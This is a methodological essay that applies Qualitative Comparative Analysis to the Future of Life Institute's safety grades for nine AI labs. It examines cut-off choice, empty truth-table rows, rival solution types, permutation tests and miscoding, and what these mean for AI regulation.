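The usual reply to these tests is that researchers should not treat all cut-offs as equally good. Like Mello, Ragin wants anchors to come from outside the data, and adds that researchers should state them openly and apply them consistently. If there are good reasons for requiring a C, a researcher who tests a D+ is studying a different question. But Ragin concedes that social scientists have few agreed standards for choosing anchors.

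In Rutten's example, a researcher studying poor households first decides what being poor means, such as being unable to pay for basic needs, and then looks for a way to measure it. The minimum wage could serve as a cut-off because a government set it with the cost of living in mind and without looking at the researcher's data. An average could not serve as a cut-off because households just above and just below it live in much the same way.

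One way to set the cut-off for AI labs is to use the institute's grading scale. A researcher who considers the partial assessments behind a C for risk assessment inadequate would have to set the cut-off well above a C. But no lab scored higher than a C+, so none would count as having the practice, and the condition couldn't distinguish between labs. Standards from older industries create the same problem, since the best framework scored only 34% in SaferAI's assessment.

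A researcher could also take the standard from the law and count a lab as having a practice if it meets the legal requirement. That standard would be clear, and the researcher would not have invented it. However, complying with the law may not be enough to prevent harm, and the standard would stop distinguishing between labs once they all complied. The institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as background, but did not use them to set grade boundaries.

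A researcher without an outside standard can look for gaps in the data and set the cut-off there. For current harms, no lab has a grade between C- and D-, which suggests a cut-off in that gap. For risk assessment, the widest gap is between C+ and D+. Rutten considers this method inferior, because a gap in a small study may only mean that a case is missing. Adding one lab with a D+ for current harms would fill most of the first gap.

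With only nine labs, a researcher can drop the grades and examine each lab directly, which Rutten considers the most accurate approach. For example, a lab could count as having the power to halt a release only if it has a body that can stop one even when the chief executive objects. OpenAI would then seem not to qualify, since the institute recommends ending its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's score would remain unknown, because the institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment there independently of executives.

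Methodologists also disagree about when to set the cut-offs. Fixing them before the analysis stops a researcher from choosing the ones that give the most attractive result. Rutten, however, advises researchers to revise a calibration that does not lead to a solution they can interpret, and holds that the most robust calibration is not always the best. Krogslund and colleagues propose reporting results for a large range of settings before arguing for particular ones.

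Rutten's advice is risky for a study of labs. The result with the cut-off at D+, where Meta is an exception, is the one most likely to look uninterpretable. Moving the cut-off to C- would remove the exception without any new evidence about Meta. Publishing the cut-offs before the institute releases its next grades would only partly guard against this, because most labs' grades change so little between editions that a researcher could guess them.

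## Combinations of practices that no lab has tried

Once a researcher has fixed the cut-offs, each lab falls into one row of the truth table, and with nine labs most rows are empty. QCA users call an empty row a remainder, and they call it limited diversity when the observed cases fill only some of the possible combinations. The result can then depend on what outcomes the researcher assumes for the combinations that no lab has tried.

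Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so k conditions give 2^k rows. Four conditions give 16 and six give 64. Nine labs can fill at most nine rows, so at least seven are empty with four conditions and at least 55 with six. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades for the four practices on 24 indicators. Scoring each indicator as present or absent would give about 16.8 million rows.

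At a cut-off of C-, the nine labs fill only three of the 16 rows:

| Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Labs | Labs with a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 of 3 |
| No | Yes | No | No | Meta | 0 of 1 |
| No | No | No | No | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 2 of 5 |

The other 13 rows are remainders. No lab has exactly two of the practices, and none has exactly three.

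More cases might still leave some combinations unobserved. In *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, Ragin and Sonnett (2004) mention a dataset of 758 people that included only 24 of 32 possible combinations of conditions, with 97% of the people in 13 of them. They consider this limited diversity normal in social life, where advantages such as education, income and a prestigious job tend to go together.

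### Why practices come in bundles

*Limited diversity and QCA solution types* (Glaesser, 2022) gives three reasons why a combination of conditions may have no cases: the sample may be too small, one condition may depend on another, or the combination may be logically impossible. More data can supply the missing cases if the sample was too small, but not if the combination is impossible.

Nine labs are a small sample for 16 rows, and the practices also depend on each other. A lab has to assess its risks before it can publish the results. The grades also overlap. One indicator for information sharing is whether a lab keeps the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which include developing a safety framework, so it is harder for a lab without a framework to score well on information sharing.

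Some rows may look empty only because outsiders cannot see what the labs do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Suppose a lab tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing about it. The reviewers would probably give it low grades for both risk assessment and information sharing, so the row for labs with good risk assessment and poor information sharing would stay empty even though such a lab exists.

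When labs adopt practices in bundles, a researcher cannot tell which of them matters. According to Ragin and Sonnett, the ideal comparison is between two cases that differ in a single condition. To show that a good record requires all four practices, a researcher would want four more labs with bad records, each missing a different one of the practices. The nine-lab table contains no such lab. Meta comes closest to the three leading labs, but it differs from them in three practices.

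### Three answers that fit equally well

The conservative solution, which some researchers call the complex solution, uses only the rows that contain cases. Only one row in the table has a consistently good record, and there is nothing to combine it with, so all four practices stay:

risk assessment · safety frameworks · governance · information sharing → good record

For the parsimonious solution, the software may count any remainder as having a good record if this makes the answer shorter. Eight rows include adequate risk assessment. One of them contains the three leading labs, and the other seven are empty. If the software counts all seven as good, the other three practices make no difference and drop out. The same procedure works for governance and for information sharing, so there are three parsimonious answers:

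risk assessment → good record

governance → good record

information sharing → good record

Each answer has a consistency of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.60, because the same three labs have all three practices. The data give no reason to prefer one answer over the others, which is called model ambiguity.

Safety frameworks alone cannot be a fourth answer, because Meta has an adequate framework and a bad record. The overall consistency for frameworks is 0.75, which would just meet the conventional threshold, but QCA applies the threshold to each row separately, and Meta's row scores 0. Only Meta's case rules out frameworks alone, and it would not if the cut-off were a C.

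The three answers would lead to different laws. The requirements below follow the institute's indicators for each domain:

| Parsimonious answer | What a regulator would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, independent testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Governance | A company structure that puts safety ahead of profit, protection for whistleblowers |
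| Information sharing | Publication of a model's system prompt and intended behaviour, reports of serious incidents to governments |

A lab could comply with any one of these laws and ignore the other two. None of the three would require a safety framework. Many readers will find it implausible that publishing a system prompt prevents harm by itself, but the consistency and coverage scores are identical, so that judgement comes from knowledge about AI.

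Each of the three answers implies a good record in seven of the 13 empty rows. Only one row has a good record under all three, the row for a lab with adequate risk assessment, governance and information sharing but no adequate framework. For the other 12 rows, the prediction depends on which answer the researcher picks.

One new lab with the right combination of practices could narrow the choice. Suppose it had adequate risk assessment and governance but poor information sharing. If its record was bad, neither risk assessment nor governance could be sufficient alone. If its record was good, information sharing could not explain it, but either of the other two practices still could.

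### Easy and difficult counterfactuals

Ragin and Sonnett found both types of solution unsatisfactory. The conservative solution may include details that don't matter, while the parsimonious solution may depend on unchecked assumptions. They proposed an intermediate solution, in which the researcher uses existing knowledge to decide which remainders would probably have the outcome. Each decision is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen in a case that doesn't exist.

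Suppose several invented labs have external testing (T) and a body with the power to halt a release (P), but do not monitor the internal use of their models (M). All of them are safe, and no lab has all three practices. The conservative solution is

T·P·~M → safe

A lab that took this as advice would not monitor its models. A researcher who has good reason to think that monitoring helps can assume that a lab with all three practices would also be safe. The two rows then combine into T·P → safe. Ragin and Sonnett call this assumption an easy counterfactual because it adds a helpful practice to a combination that already works.

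A difficult counterfactual removes a helpful practice. If all the safe labs had T, P and M, a researcher could drop monitoring (M) from the combination only by assuming that a lab would stay safe without it. Ragin and Sonnett allow this assumption but ask for detailed argument and evidence to support it.

In the nine-lab table, the labs with a consistently good record have all four practices. Any simplification would require a difficult counterfactual, namely that a lab missing at least one of these practices would also have a consistently good record. The intermediate solution is therefore the same as the conservative one.

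Even easy counterfactuals can be wrong because, as Glaesser points out, researchers usually assume that a condition works in the same direction whatever the other conditions are. External testing might reduce risk at a lab with strong security but increase it at a lab with weak security, where giving outsiders access to an unreleased model could make it easier to steal. QCA users choose the method because they expect conditions to work differently in different combinations, so they need a specific reason to assume that a practice always helps.

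Ragin and Sonnett demonstrated their approach on Olav Schram Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries into respecting international fishing agreements. Five attempts succeeded. Stokke used five conditions, and the ten cases covered eight of the 32 possible combinations. In the parsimonious solution, shaming worked if the change was not inconvenient for the target, or if the target both needed future deals and faced political costs at home.

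But in all five successes, the critics could also cite the agreement's own scientific advisers. The parsimonious solution omits this scientific support, while the intermediate solution includes it in both routes. A campaigner who followed the parsimonious solution might leave out something that every successful campaign had.

The fishing data also show how researchers can overlook model ambiguity. Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, give a second parsimonious solution that fits all ten cases. It has three routes instead of two, so standard software, which searches for the solution with the fewest routes, does not report it.

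### Does a solution have to contain only causes?

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner rejects the intermediate solution when the aim is to find causes. His argument in *Parsimony and Causality* starts from the idea that a cause must make a difference to its effect. Suppose that countries with high income, strong left parties and few foreign residents always have high levels of education. Then countries with those three features and a blond prime minister also always have high levels of education. The longer combination is sufficient too, but the prime minister's hair color makes no difference to education.

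Governance could be as irrelevant as the blond hair in the nine-lab table. No lab has the other three practices without it, so the data don't show that it makes a difference. The same is true of each of the other practices. The conservative solution therefore doesn't prove that all four practices help prevent harm.

The meaningless coin toss also supports Baumgartner's side. It always stays in the conservative solution at a cut-off of C, but the shortest parsimonious solutions include it only if all three labs with good records toss one side and all six others toss the other, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

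Baumgartner also tested the solution types on an invented causal structure with two true causes and two irrelevant conditions. The structure allowed eight of the 16 combinations, and the data included all eight. Only the parsimonious solution recovered the two causes and nothing else. But producing it required assuming an outcome for six missing combinations, five of which were impossible under the structure that generated the data. Glaesser notes that Alrik Thiem also considers only the parsimonious solution correct, and that Thiem's QCA software does not offer the intermediate one.

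These arguments support using the parsimonious solution to explain why labs have good records, but they do not make it a safe basis for advice. Baumgartner's test used complete data, in which every possible combination was present. But many of the combinations missing from the nine-lab table are probably possible, and a lab could adopt one next year.

### Limits on what researchers may assume

Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann developed the enhanced standard analysis to keep untenable assumptions out of QCA. An assumption is untenable if it concerns an impossible remainder, such as pregnant men in a study of the causes of thrombosis, or if it contradicts something the researcher has already concluded. For example, if scientific support is necessary for successful shaming, a researcher should not assume that an attempt without it would succeed. Yet the parsimonious solution to the fishing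 study relied on that assumption for ten of its 16 remainders. In the enhanced standard analysis, the researcher first finds the necessary conditions and then rules out assumptions that conflict with them.

Cooper and Glaesser object that the "necessary" conditions may only look necessary because of limited diversity in the data. The fishing data fill only one of the 16 possible rows without scientific support, which is little evidence for a rule about the other 15.

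Cooper and Glaesser also apply the procedure to failure. Every failed attempt involved an inconvenient change, so inconvenience looks necessary for failure. If it is, a convenient change should be sufficient for success. An attempt that asked for a convenient change without scientific support would then succeed under one rule and fail under the other. The researcher can avoid the contradiction only by declaring that no such attempt could exist, and Cooper and Glaesser see no obvious reason to believe that.

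A similar conflict can arise in the nine-lab table when a researcher explains bad records as well as good ones. Only Meta's row has a consistently bad record, and one of the parsimonious answers for it is that a safety framework without adequate risk assessment leads to a bad record. A researcher who accepts both this and "governance → good record" has assumed that a lab with a framework and governance but without adequate risk assessment would have both a good and a bad record.

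Safety advice is better with a rule that blocks doubtful assumptions than without one, because such a rule makes it harder to drop a practice that every successful case shared. But the rule about necessary conditions wouldn't help with the nine labs, because none of the four practices is necessary for a good record.

Thiem argued that the procedure tends to block every assumption and so return the conservative solution. Schneider (2018) replied in *Realists and Idealists in QCA* that this happens only if researchers treat trivial conditions as necessary. Schneider also conceded that only the parsimonious solution allows causal conclusions under the theory of causation Baumgartner relies on, but argued that real data seldom meet that theory's requirements.

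To support this, Schneider ran 84 analyses of the 21 datasets that Thiem had used. To count as causally interpretable, a solution had to be consistent as both a sufficient and a necessary condition, and free of model ambiguity. Only 17 of the 84 passed. The nine-lab table would fail two of these tests, because it has three rival answers and each scores only 0.60 as a necessary condition.

In *Critical Tension*, Dușa (2022) argues that sufficiency and parsimony are in tension, and that a good solution has to satisfy both. Glaesser recounts an example Dușa takes from another researcher, in which two professors must both agree before a student passes an exam, but one always defers to the other. The records therefore contain only cases where both agreed or both refused. A parsimonious analysis would imply that one professor's approval is enough, although the rules require two.

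Glaesser thinks we can draw only a narrow lesson from the example, because the deference makes disagreement impossible. As long as the deference lasts, one professor's approval predicts the result. For a regulator, the danger is that a similar pattern among labs may not last. If labs with good risk assessment also have good governance only because both are customary among the leading companies, a law that required just one could end the custom.

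### What happened when the empty rows had cases

Glaesser checked the solution types against real data. The study followed 149 people who had attended the Hauptschule, the most basic type of German secondary school, to see which of them gained a higher qualification than that school normally gives. The four conditions were sex, a recommendation for a more demanding school, a parent with at least an intermediate school qualification, and a parent in the salariat, roughly the professional and managerial class. All 16 rows contained people, but Glaesser then treated the nine rows with fewer than ten people as if they were empty.

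| Solution | Sufficient combinations |
|---|---|
| All 16 rows | Better recommendation, an educated parent and a salariat parent; or female, better recommendation and an educated parent |
| Conservative | Female, better recommendation, an educated parent and *no* salariat parent; or male, better recommendation, an educated parent and a salariat parent |
| Intermediate | The same as with all 16 rows |
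| Parsimonious | A salariat parent; or female and better recommendation |

The intermediate solution did best because Glaesser's assumptions about education, class and recommendations were right. When Glaesser deliberately used implausible assumptions, the intermediate solution changed and sometimes became identical to the conservative one.

The parsimonious solution dropped too many conditions, leaving a salariat parent as sufficient on its own for a higher qualification. Of the 31 people in the hidden rows who had such a parent, only 15 had gained a higher qualification, so a policy based on that solution would have failed about half of them.

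The conservative solution contained a different error. It included the absence of a salariat parent among the conditions for women, but that condition only reflected which cases happened to remain in the data. For labs, the equivalent would be advice not to monitor, as in the T·P·~M example. An easy counterfactual removes this kind of error at little risk, so researchers who want a safe recommendation have good reason to prefer the intermediate solution when the conservative one includes the absence of a useful practice.

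### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner argues that QCA needs impossible assumptions because of how its algorithm removes conditions. It removes a condition only when two rows differ in that condition alone and have the same outcome, as in the example of the twelve invented labs. If one of the rows is empty, the researcher has to fill it with an assumption. Baumgartner developed coincidence analysis (CNA) as an alternative that doesn't need such pairs.

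CNA starts with a sufficient combination, removes one condition, and checks whether any case has the remaining conditions without the outcome. If there is no such case, the condition was redundant. With the nine labs and a requirement of perfect consistency, the steps are:

1. Remove risk assessment from the four practices. No lab has the other three and a bad record, so risk assessment is redundant.
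2. Remove safety frameworks. No lab has both governance and information sharing and a bad record, so frameworks are redundant too.
3. Remove governance. No lab has adequate information sharing and a bad record, so information sharing remains as the answer.

Removing the practices in a different order leaves risk assessment or governance instead. Frameworks never remain alone, because Meta is a counterexample to the claim that frameworks alone are enough. CNA thus yields the same three rivals as the parsimonious solution, and it requires no assumptions about labs that do not exist.

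The claim that adequate information sharing is enough on its own relies on the table containing no counterexample. That is weak evidence, because nobody has observed a lab with adequate information sharing and nothing else. A regulator who required only information sharing would be guessing how such a lab would behave, whichever algorithm produced the recommendation.

CNA can also look for relations among the conditions. At a cut-off of C-, it would show that risk assessment, governance and information sharing always occur together in these labs. A researcher would then know that the three columns contain the same information, but not whether one practice leads to the others or something else produces all three.

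CNA and QCA can disagree when data are imperfect, partly because QCA applies the consistency threshold to rows, whereas CNA applies it to the shortened combination. At a threshold of 0.75, CNA would therefore accept safety frameworks alone as a fourth rival answer. CNA also tests whether the causes together account for the outcome. No answer that meets the consistency threshold covers more than 60% of the good records, so if the researcher required a coverage of 0.75, CNA would return no answer, which may be the most useful result for someone about to write a regulation.

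### Unneeded practices cost less than missing ones

Glaesser suggests that researchers ask which type of mistake they would rather make. The parsimonious solution may include combinations that turn out not to work, so a lab relying on it could go without a practice it needed. The conservative solution may exclude combinations that do work, which could lead a lab to keep a practice it didn't need.

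Simulations by Baumgartner, the leading defender of parsimony, support the cautious choice. Baumgartner's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* (2021) distinguishes finding the causes of an outcome from finding a set of conditions that is enough for it. Such a set can include conditions that contribute nothing. For example, if a city has power whenever its hydroelectric plant is running and the line is intact, it also has power when both are true and its nuclear plant is off, even though turning off the nuclear plant doesn't help.

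Baumgartner invented 1,000 causal structures, generated data from each, and removed between 6% and 50% of the possible combinations. Some of the data also contained errors. Averaged over the trials with yes-or-no scores, 85% of the combinations in conservative solutions were reliable recipes under ideal background conditions, compared with 64% in parsimonious solutions. The parsimonious solution was best at finding recipes with no useless ingredients, but only 39% of its combinations met that standard. In the nine-lab table, 81% of the rows are empty, well above the range Baumgartner tested, although some of the empty rows may represent impossible combinations.

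A simple calculation shows when caution is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a practice is needed, L the harm from going without it if it is needed, and c the cost of keeping it. Keeping the practice is the better choice when

p × L > c

Suppose that exactly one of risk assessment, governance and information sharing is responsible for the labs' good records, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A regulator who required only one would have a two-in-three chance of choosing the wrong one. Each practice is worth requiring if the harm it might prevent is more than three times its cost. Requiring all three would include the one that works, but also two that are unnecessary.

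Unnecessary rules can take staff away from useful safety work and keep smaller companies out of the market. But the outcome in the nine-lab table is only a grade for current harms, and the Future of Life Institute believes its evidence for that grade probably understates those harms. A practice that makes no difference to a C- may still affect harms that the grade misses.

Regulation would also change which combinations of practices labs use. If a law required only risk assessment, labs could drop the other three practices and end up with a combination no lab has tried. A law requiring all four would keep labs on a combination with which three labs have had good records. Three good records are thin evidence, but there is none for any of the 13 untried combinations.

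Labs may fill some of the empty rows without any change in the law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. If one of the three leading labs weakened its safety framework enough to fall below the cut-off but kept its other practices, it would enter the one empty row for which all three parsimonious answers imply a good record. A bad record there would refute all three answers, but researchers would see it only after the harm had happened.

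## Patterns that arise by chance

The three leading labs could share both a set of practices and a good record by coincidence. At a cut-off of C-, five of the nine labs have good records, and those five records could be distributed among the nine labs in 126 ways. If they were distributed at random, there would be a 64% chance (81 of the 126 ways) that at least one row of the truth table would contain only labs with good records. QCA would classify that row as a perfectly consistent sufficient combination.

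Most perfect rows that arise by chance contain only one lab. Meta, for example, is alone in its row, so a good record for Meta would make the row perfect. If the researcher ignores rows with only one lab, the share of deals that produce a perfect row falls to 13%.

QCA also searches many combinations. Each can require a practice, require its absence or ignore it, so four practices form 3^4 − 1 = 80 combinations and six form 728. Because QCA reports every combination that fits, a chance match is more likely than if a researcher named one combination in advance and tested only that.

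The sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed reassigning the values in a dataset at random, running QCA again, and checking whether it still returns a solution. Gibson and Vann (2018) later turned this check into software in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*. Defenders of QCA replied that researchers already filter out random patterns by requiring high consistency and a minimum number of cases per row. But requiring high consistency offers little protection when the outcome is common. If 90% of cases have the outcome, a combination unrelated to it will still have a consistency of about 0.9 on average.

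### How many conditions nine labs can support

Methodologists have run crisp-set QCA on randomly generated tables and found that it could distinguish real data from random data only when there were few enough conditions for the number of cases. The simulations also implied an upper limit on the number of conditions in any one analysis.

The limits exist because, with many conditions and few cases, almost every case has a row to itself, so nothing can contradict the solution. The table below gives the chance of finding no contradiction when a coin toss decides every practice and every record:

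| Conditions | Nine labs | Twelve labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 2% |
| 4 | 32% | 13% |
| 5 | 57% | 36% |
| 6 | 75% | 60% |

With four meaningless conditions, QCA would explain the records of all nine labs without a contradiction about a third of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, a researcher could use two conditions with nine labs, or three with twelve.

Real labs adopt practices in bundles, so they share rows more often than coin tosses would suggest, which makes chance patterns easier to detect.

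Some methodologists reject these limits. They point out that random data can reproduce any dataset that a real causal structure generates, so no ratio of cases to conditions can distinguish the two. They also argue that the limits lead to wrong causal conclusions. For labs, a limit of two conditions could mean leaving out one as important as capability.

### Braumoeller's permutation test

A more direct approach is to measure how often chance would produce a pattern as good as the one in the data. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, adapted a standard statistical tool, the permutation test, for this purpose. The original software is no longer maintained, but its code survives in drhutools' *A Simple Permutation Test for Type I Error in fsQCA*, part of a package for the statistical language R. For a sufficient combination, it works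 as follows:

1. Calculate the combination's consistency in the real data.
2. Leave each case's membership in the combination unchanged, but shuffle the outcomes among the cases.
3. Calculate the consistency again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
5. Count the share of shuffles in which the consistency was at least as high as in the real data.

That share is the p-value, so a p-value of 0.30 means that 30% of shuffles did at least as well as the real data. The software also repeats the comparison with the number of counterexamples, which are cases with higher membership in the combination than in the outcome. Shuffling keeps the same set of outcomes, so the test, unlike a fixed consistency threshold, accounts for how common success is.

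The test then has to allow for the number of combinations that QCA examined. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who runs 16 independent tests on random data has a 56% chance of getting at least one significant result. Braumoeller therefore adjusts the p-values, and the software uses Holm's method by default. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. According to the documentation, drhutools' *fsQCApermTest*, the number of tests generally equals the number of rows in the truth table, even if the researcher reports only a few combinations.

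Braumoeller applied the test to a study of the Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in late 2010, and concluded that even very strong QCA results may plausibly be due to chance. The study, Hussain and Howard's *What Best Explains Successful Protest Cascades?*, compared 20 countries to explain why some protest movements succeeded. It used nine conditions, including income, unemployment, internet use and dependence on fuel exports. Nine conditions make 512 rows, so with only 20 countries, at least 492 rows were empty.

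They reported four combinations for success, with consistencies from 0.87 to 0.95. The article prints every country's scores, so it is possible to calculate what consistency each combination would have, on average, if the success scores were in random order:

| Combination | Published consistency | Recalculated from printed scores | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fuel dependence, small youth population | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
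| Low fuel dependence, high internet use, low unemployment | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Low fuel dependence, high internet use, high inequality | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Relatively democratic, low fuel dependence, few mobile phones, low unemployment | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The published and recalculated figures differ slightly, apparently because the analysis used different success scores from the printed ones. On both sets of figures, the first three combinations do little or no better than random order. The fourth does better, but about 16% of shuffles would match its 0.98, even before correcting for the 512 rows.

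Consistency is so high after shuffling because success was common and membership in the combinations was low. Thirteen of the 20 countries score above 0.5 for success, including Saudi Arabia, where the government made concessions and stayed in power. Most countries score well below 0.5 on each combination, so counterexamples are rare however the success scores are shuffled.

### Why no pattern across nine labs passes

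Nine labs are few enough to count every possible arrangement, so 10,000 random shuffles are unnecessary. There are 84 ways to choose three labs out of nine. At a cut-off of C-, five labs have good records, and ten of the 84 trios include only labs from those five. The probability that three given labs would all have good records by chance is therefore 10/84, or about 0.12.

The same calculation works at the other cut-offs:

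| Cut-off | Combination | Labs with it that have good records | Probability by chance | Corrected for 16 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D+ | All four practices | 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C- | All four practices | 3 of 3 | 0.12 | 1 |
| C | All four practices | 2 of 2 | 0.08 | 1 |
| C | Risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing | 3 of 3 | 0.012 | 0.19 |

Only the last result looks convincing before the correction. The three labs with that combination are also the only three with good records, and the probability of an exact match by chance is 1/84, or 0.012. The correction multiplies this by 16, which gives 0.19, well above 0.05.

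No other set of grades would have changed this result. With nine labs, the match least likely to arise by chance is one in which four or five labs have a combination and exactly those labs have good records. Its probability is 1/126. A table with four conditions has 16 rows, so the corrected value is 16 times that, or 0.13, and even a perfect pattern fails the test. With two conditions and four rows, the corrected value would be 0.03, so a perfect pattern could pass.

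Thirteen of the 16 rows are empty and cannot produce a false positive, so one could fairly correct for only the three rows that contain labs. This gives a corrected value of 0.036, which passes. That is reasonable if the researcher chose C as the cut-off before looking at the grades. If the researcher tried D+, C- and C and reported the best result, there were three times as many chances to pass, and the corrected value rises to about 0.11. That figure is rough because the results at neighbouring cut-offs overlap, but making no correction for the choice of cut-off would be a bigger mistake.

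Passing the shuffle test would show only that a random arrangement of the records is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. The test cannot detect whether reviewers at the Future of Life Institute let a lab's practices influence their view of its harms, or whether the analysis omits a condition such as capability.

### Running the whole analysis on random data

Gibson and Vann tested the whole QCA procedure rather than one combination at a time. Their software creates 2,000 random datasets that match the real one in the number of cases, the number of conditions and the share of cases in each set. It then runs QCA on each dataset with the researcher's settings and counts how often QCA returns any solution.

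They first ran a larger simulation, with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions, to see which settings protect against chance patterns. The most effective setting was the minimum number of cases per row, where each additional case required roughly halved the odds of finding a solution in random data. Choosing the conservative solution over the parsimonious one also more than halved those odds, which is another reason for caution when advising labs.

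A stricter consistency threshold reduced the chance of a spurious solution mainly when the outcome was rare. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut that probability from about 0.5 to 0.2 when each case had a 10% chance of the outcome, but slightly increased it when each case had a 90% chance. Adding cases without changing the other settings also made spurious solutions slightly more likely, probably because more rows then had enough cases to be included.

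Gibson and Vann demonstrated the software on rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, in Florida's 67 counties, 19 of which had at least one rally. Using five conditions, a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one county per row, they found three combinations, all with perfect consistency. But 94% of the random datasets also produced a solution.

They concluded from this that the three combinations were probably random, which doesn't follow. One combination described seven counties, and all seven had held rallies. The chance that seven given counties would all be among the 19 is about 1 in 17,000, and still only about 1 in 540 after multiplying by the 32 rows. The other two combinations described two counties and one county, and chance could easily explain either. The 94% shows that these settings would produce a result from almost any data, but it isn't the probability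 that a particular combination is due to chance.

Raising the minimum to three counties per row and the consistency threshold to 0.90 left one combination, which covered six counties. It was reported as significant at the 0.01 level, although 6% of random datasets still produced a solution with those settings.

Raising the minimum number of cases per row is less useful for labs. At a cut-off of C, requiring three labs per row leaves no consistent row, so QCA returns no solution.

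### Strict tests also miss real effects

A test that rejects chance patterns will also reject some real ones. *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Rohlfing 2018) extended the permutation test to estimate its power, the probability that it detects a combination that really does lead to the outcome. In simulations, power ranged from 0 to 1, depending on the number of cases and the strength of the relation. Rohlfing also examined 63 truth-table analyses and judged about half to have low power, even under the most favourable assumptions. If power is low, a researcher may wrongly exclude a truth-table row from minimisation, which can change the whole solution.

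Suppose three of nine labs have a combination that always keeps a lab safe, and each of the other six has an even chance of being safe for some other reason. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if at most one of those six is safe, which happens in 11% of such studies. In the other 89%, the test would miss a combination that works perfectly. With a correction for 16 rows, the test would always miss the combination, because no pattern across nine labs can produce a low enough p-value.

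Rohlfing recommends estimating power and the required number of cases before the analysis. With twelve labs and four conditions, a pattern could pass the full correction, but only if between four and eight labs had the combination and those labs, and no others, had good records. The pattern would fail if even one other lab stayed safe by a different route, because with so few cases the test counts a second route to safety as evidence that the pattern arose by chance.

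The best remedy is to test fewer combinations. A researcher who names one combination, the cut-offs and the outcome in advance does not need to correct for multiple tests, and the perfect match at C would then pass the significance test at p = 0.012. But the prediction has to be about something not yet known, and most labs' next grades are easy to guess.

### What knowledge of the labs would have to show

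The permutation test uses only the nine labs. It measures how often their records would match the practices equally well if the records were shuffled among the labs. Many QCA users think statistical tests are the wrong standard for a method that only describes its cases, but this test doesn't require the cases to be a sample from a larger population.

A better argument is that researchers can detect a coincidence by going back to the cases. If a combination of practices matched the outcome by chance, they should find nothing that connects the two. This can work with very few cases, because one document showing that a test found a dangerous flaw and delayed a release may be more informative than any p-value for nine labs.

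A researcher can explain almost any pattern after seeing it. Hussain and Howard knew their cases in detail, down to casualties, arrests and concessions in each country. Yet they described the first of their four combinations as including relatively authoritarian government, when it requires a relatively democratic one. Higher scores on their political system scale mean more democracy, with Saudi Arabia at 0.01 and Lebanon at 1. They also emphasised the importance of mobile phones, but the only combination that involves phones requires there to be few.

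To screen out chance patterns among labs, a researcher would need a record of particular decisions. The record would have to show that a safety practice was in place before a danger arose, that the practice revealed the danger, and that someone with authority over the release then changed it. It would also have to include the times the practice failed, and evidence from other labs of what happens when nobody catches the same danger.

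Public evidence seldom goes that far, but it can rule out some explanations. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to decisions about deployment, so those thresholds are unlikely to have prevented a release. It also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, rather than afterwards. A late assessment cannot explain why nothing went wrong before it took place. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so a researcher who relied on the policy alone would credit Meta with a protection that its employees may not have.

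A researcher could guard against convenient stories by asking a colleague who doesn't know the labs' outcomes to predict them from these records. If the colleague did no better than guessing, the case knowledge would be little evidence that the pattern was real.

A researcher has to check an explanation for one lab's record against other labs. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have good records at a cut-off of C- without any of the four practices, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It says the same about DeepSeek, which received a D- for current harms, so regulation alone doesn't explain the two good records.

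## Miscoded cases and the dispute over testing the method

All the calculations so far assume that the labs' grades are correct. At a cut-off of C-, the three labs with all four practices have good records, so the combination has a consistency of 3/3. If an accurate grade for Google DeepMind on current harms would fall below C-, consistency would drop to 2/3, or 0.67, below the conventional minimum of 0.75. No other row of the truth table reaches that minimum, so QCA would find no sufficient combination.

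A similar error at OpenAI or Anthropic would have the same effect. If the reviewers graded Meta too harshly and its record is actually good, Meta's row would become perfectly consistent. QCA would then count an adequate safety framework with none of the other three practices as a second route to a good record. A single error at any of the other five labs would not change the result, because they share a row with mixed outcomes whose consistency stays below the minimum either way. Four of the nine possible errors in the outcome therefore change the result.

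Miscoding a practice can also change the solution. If Google DeepMind's C- for governance should have been lower, governance drops out of the solution, as it does with a cut-off of C. The table has 45 entries, five for each lab (four practices and an outcome). For 22 of these entries, changing that entry alone alters the conservative solution.

### Where the errors would come from

Some errors would come from crediting labs with commitments they do not keep. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what these companies do.

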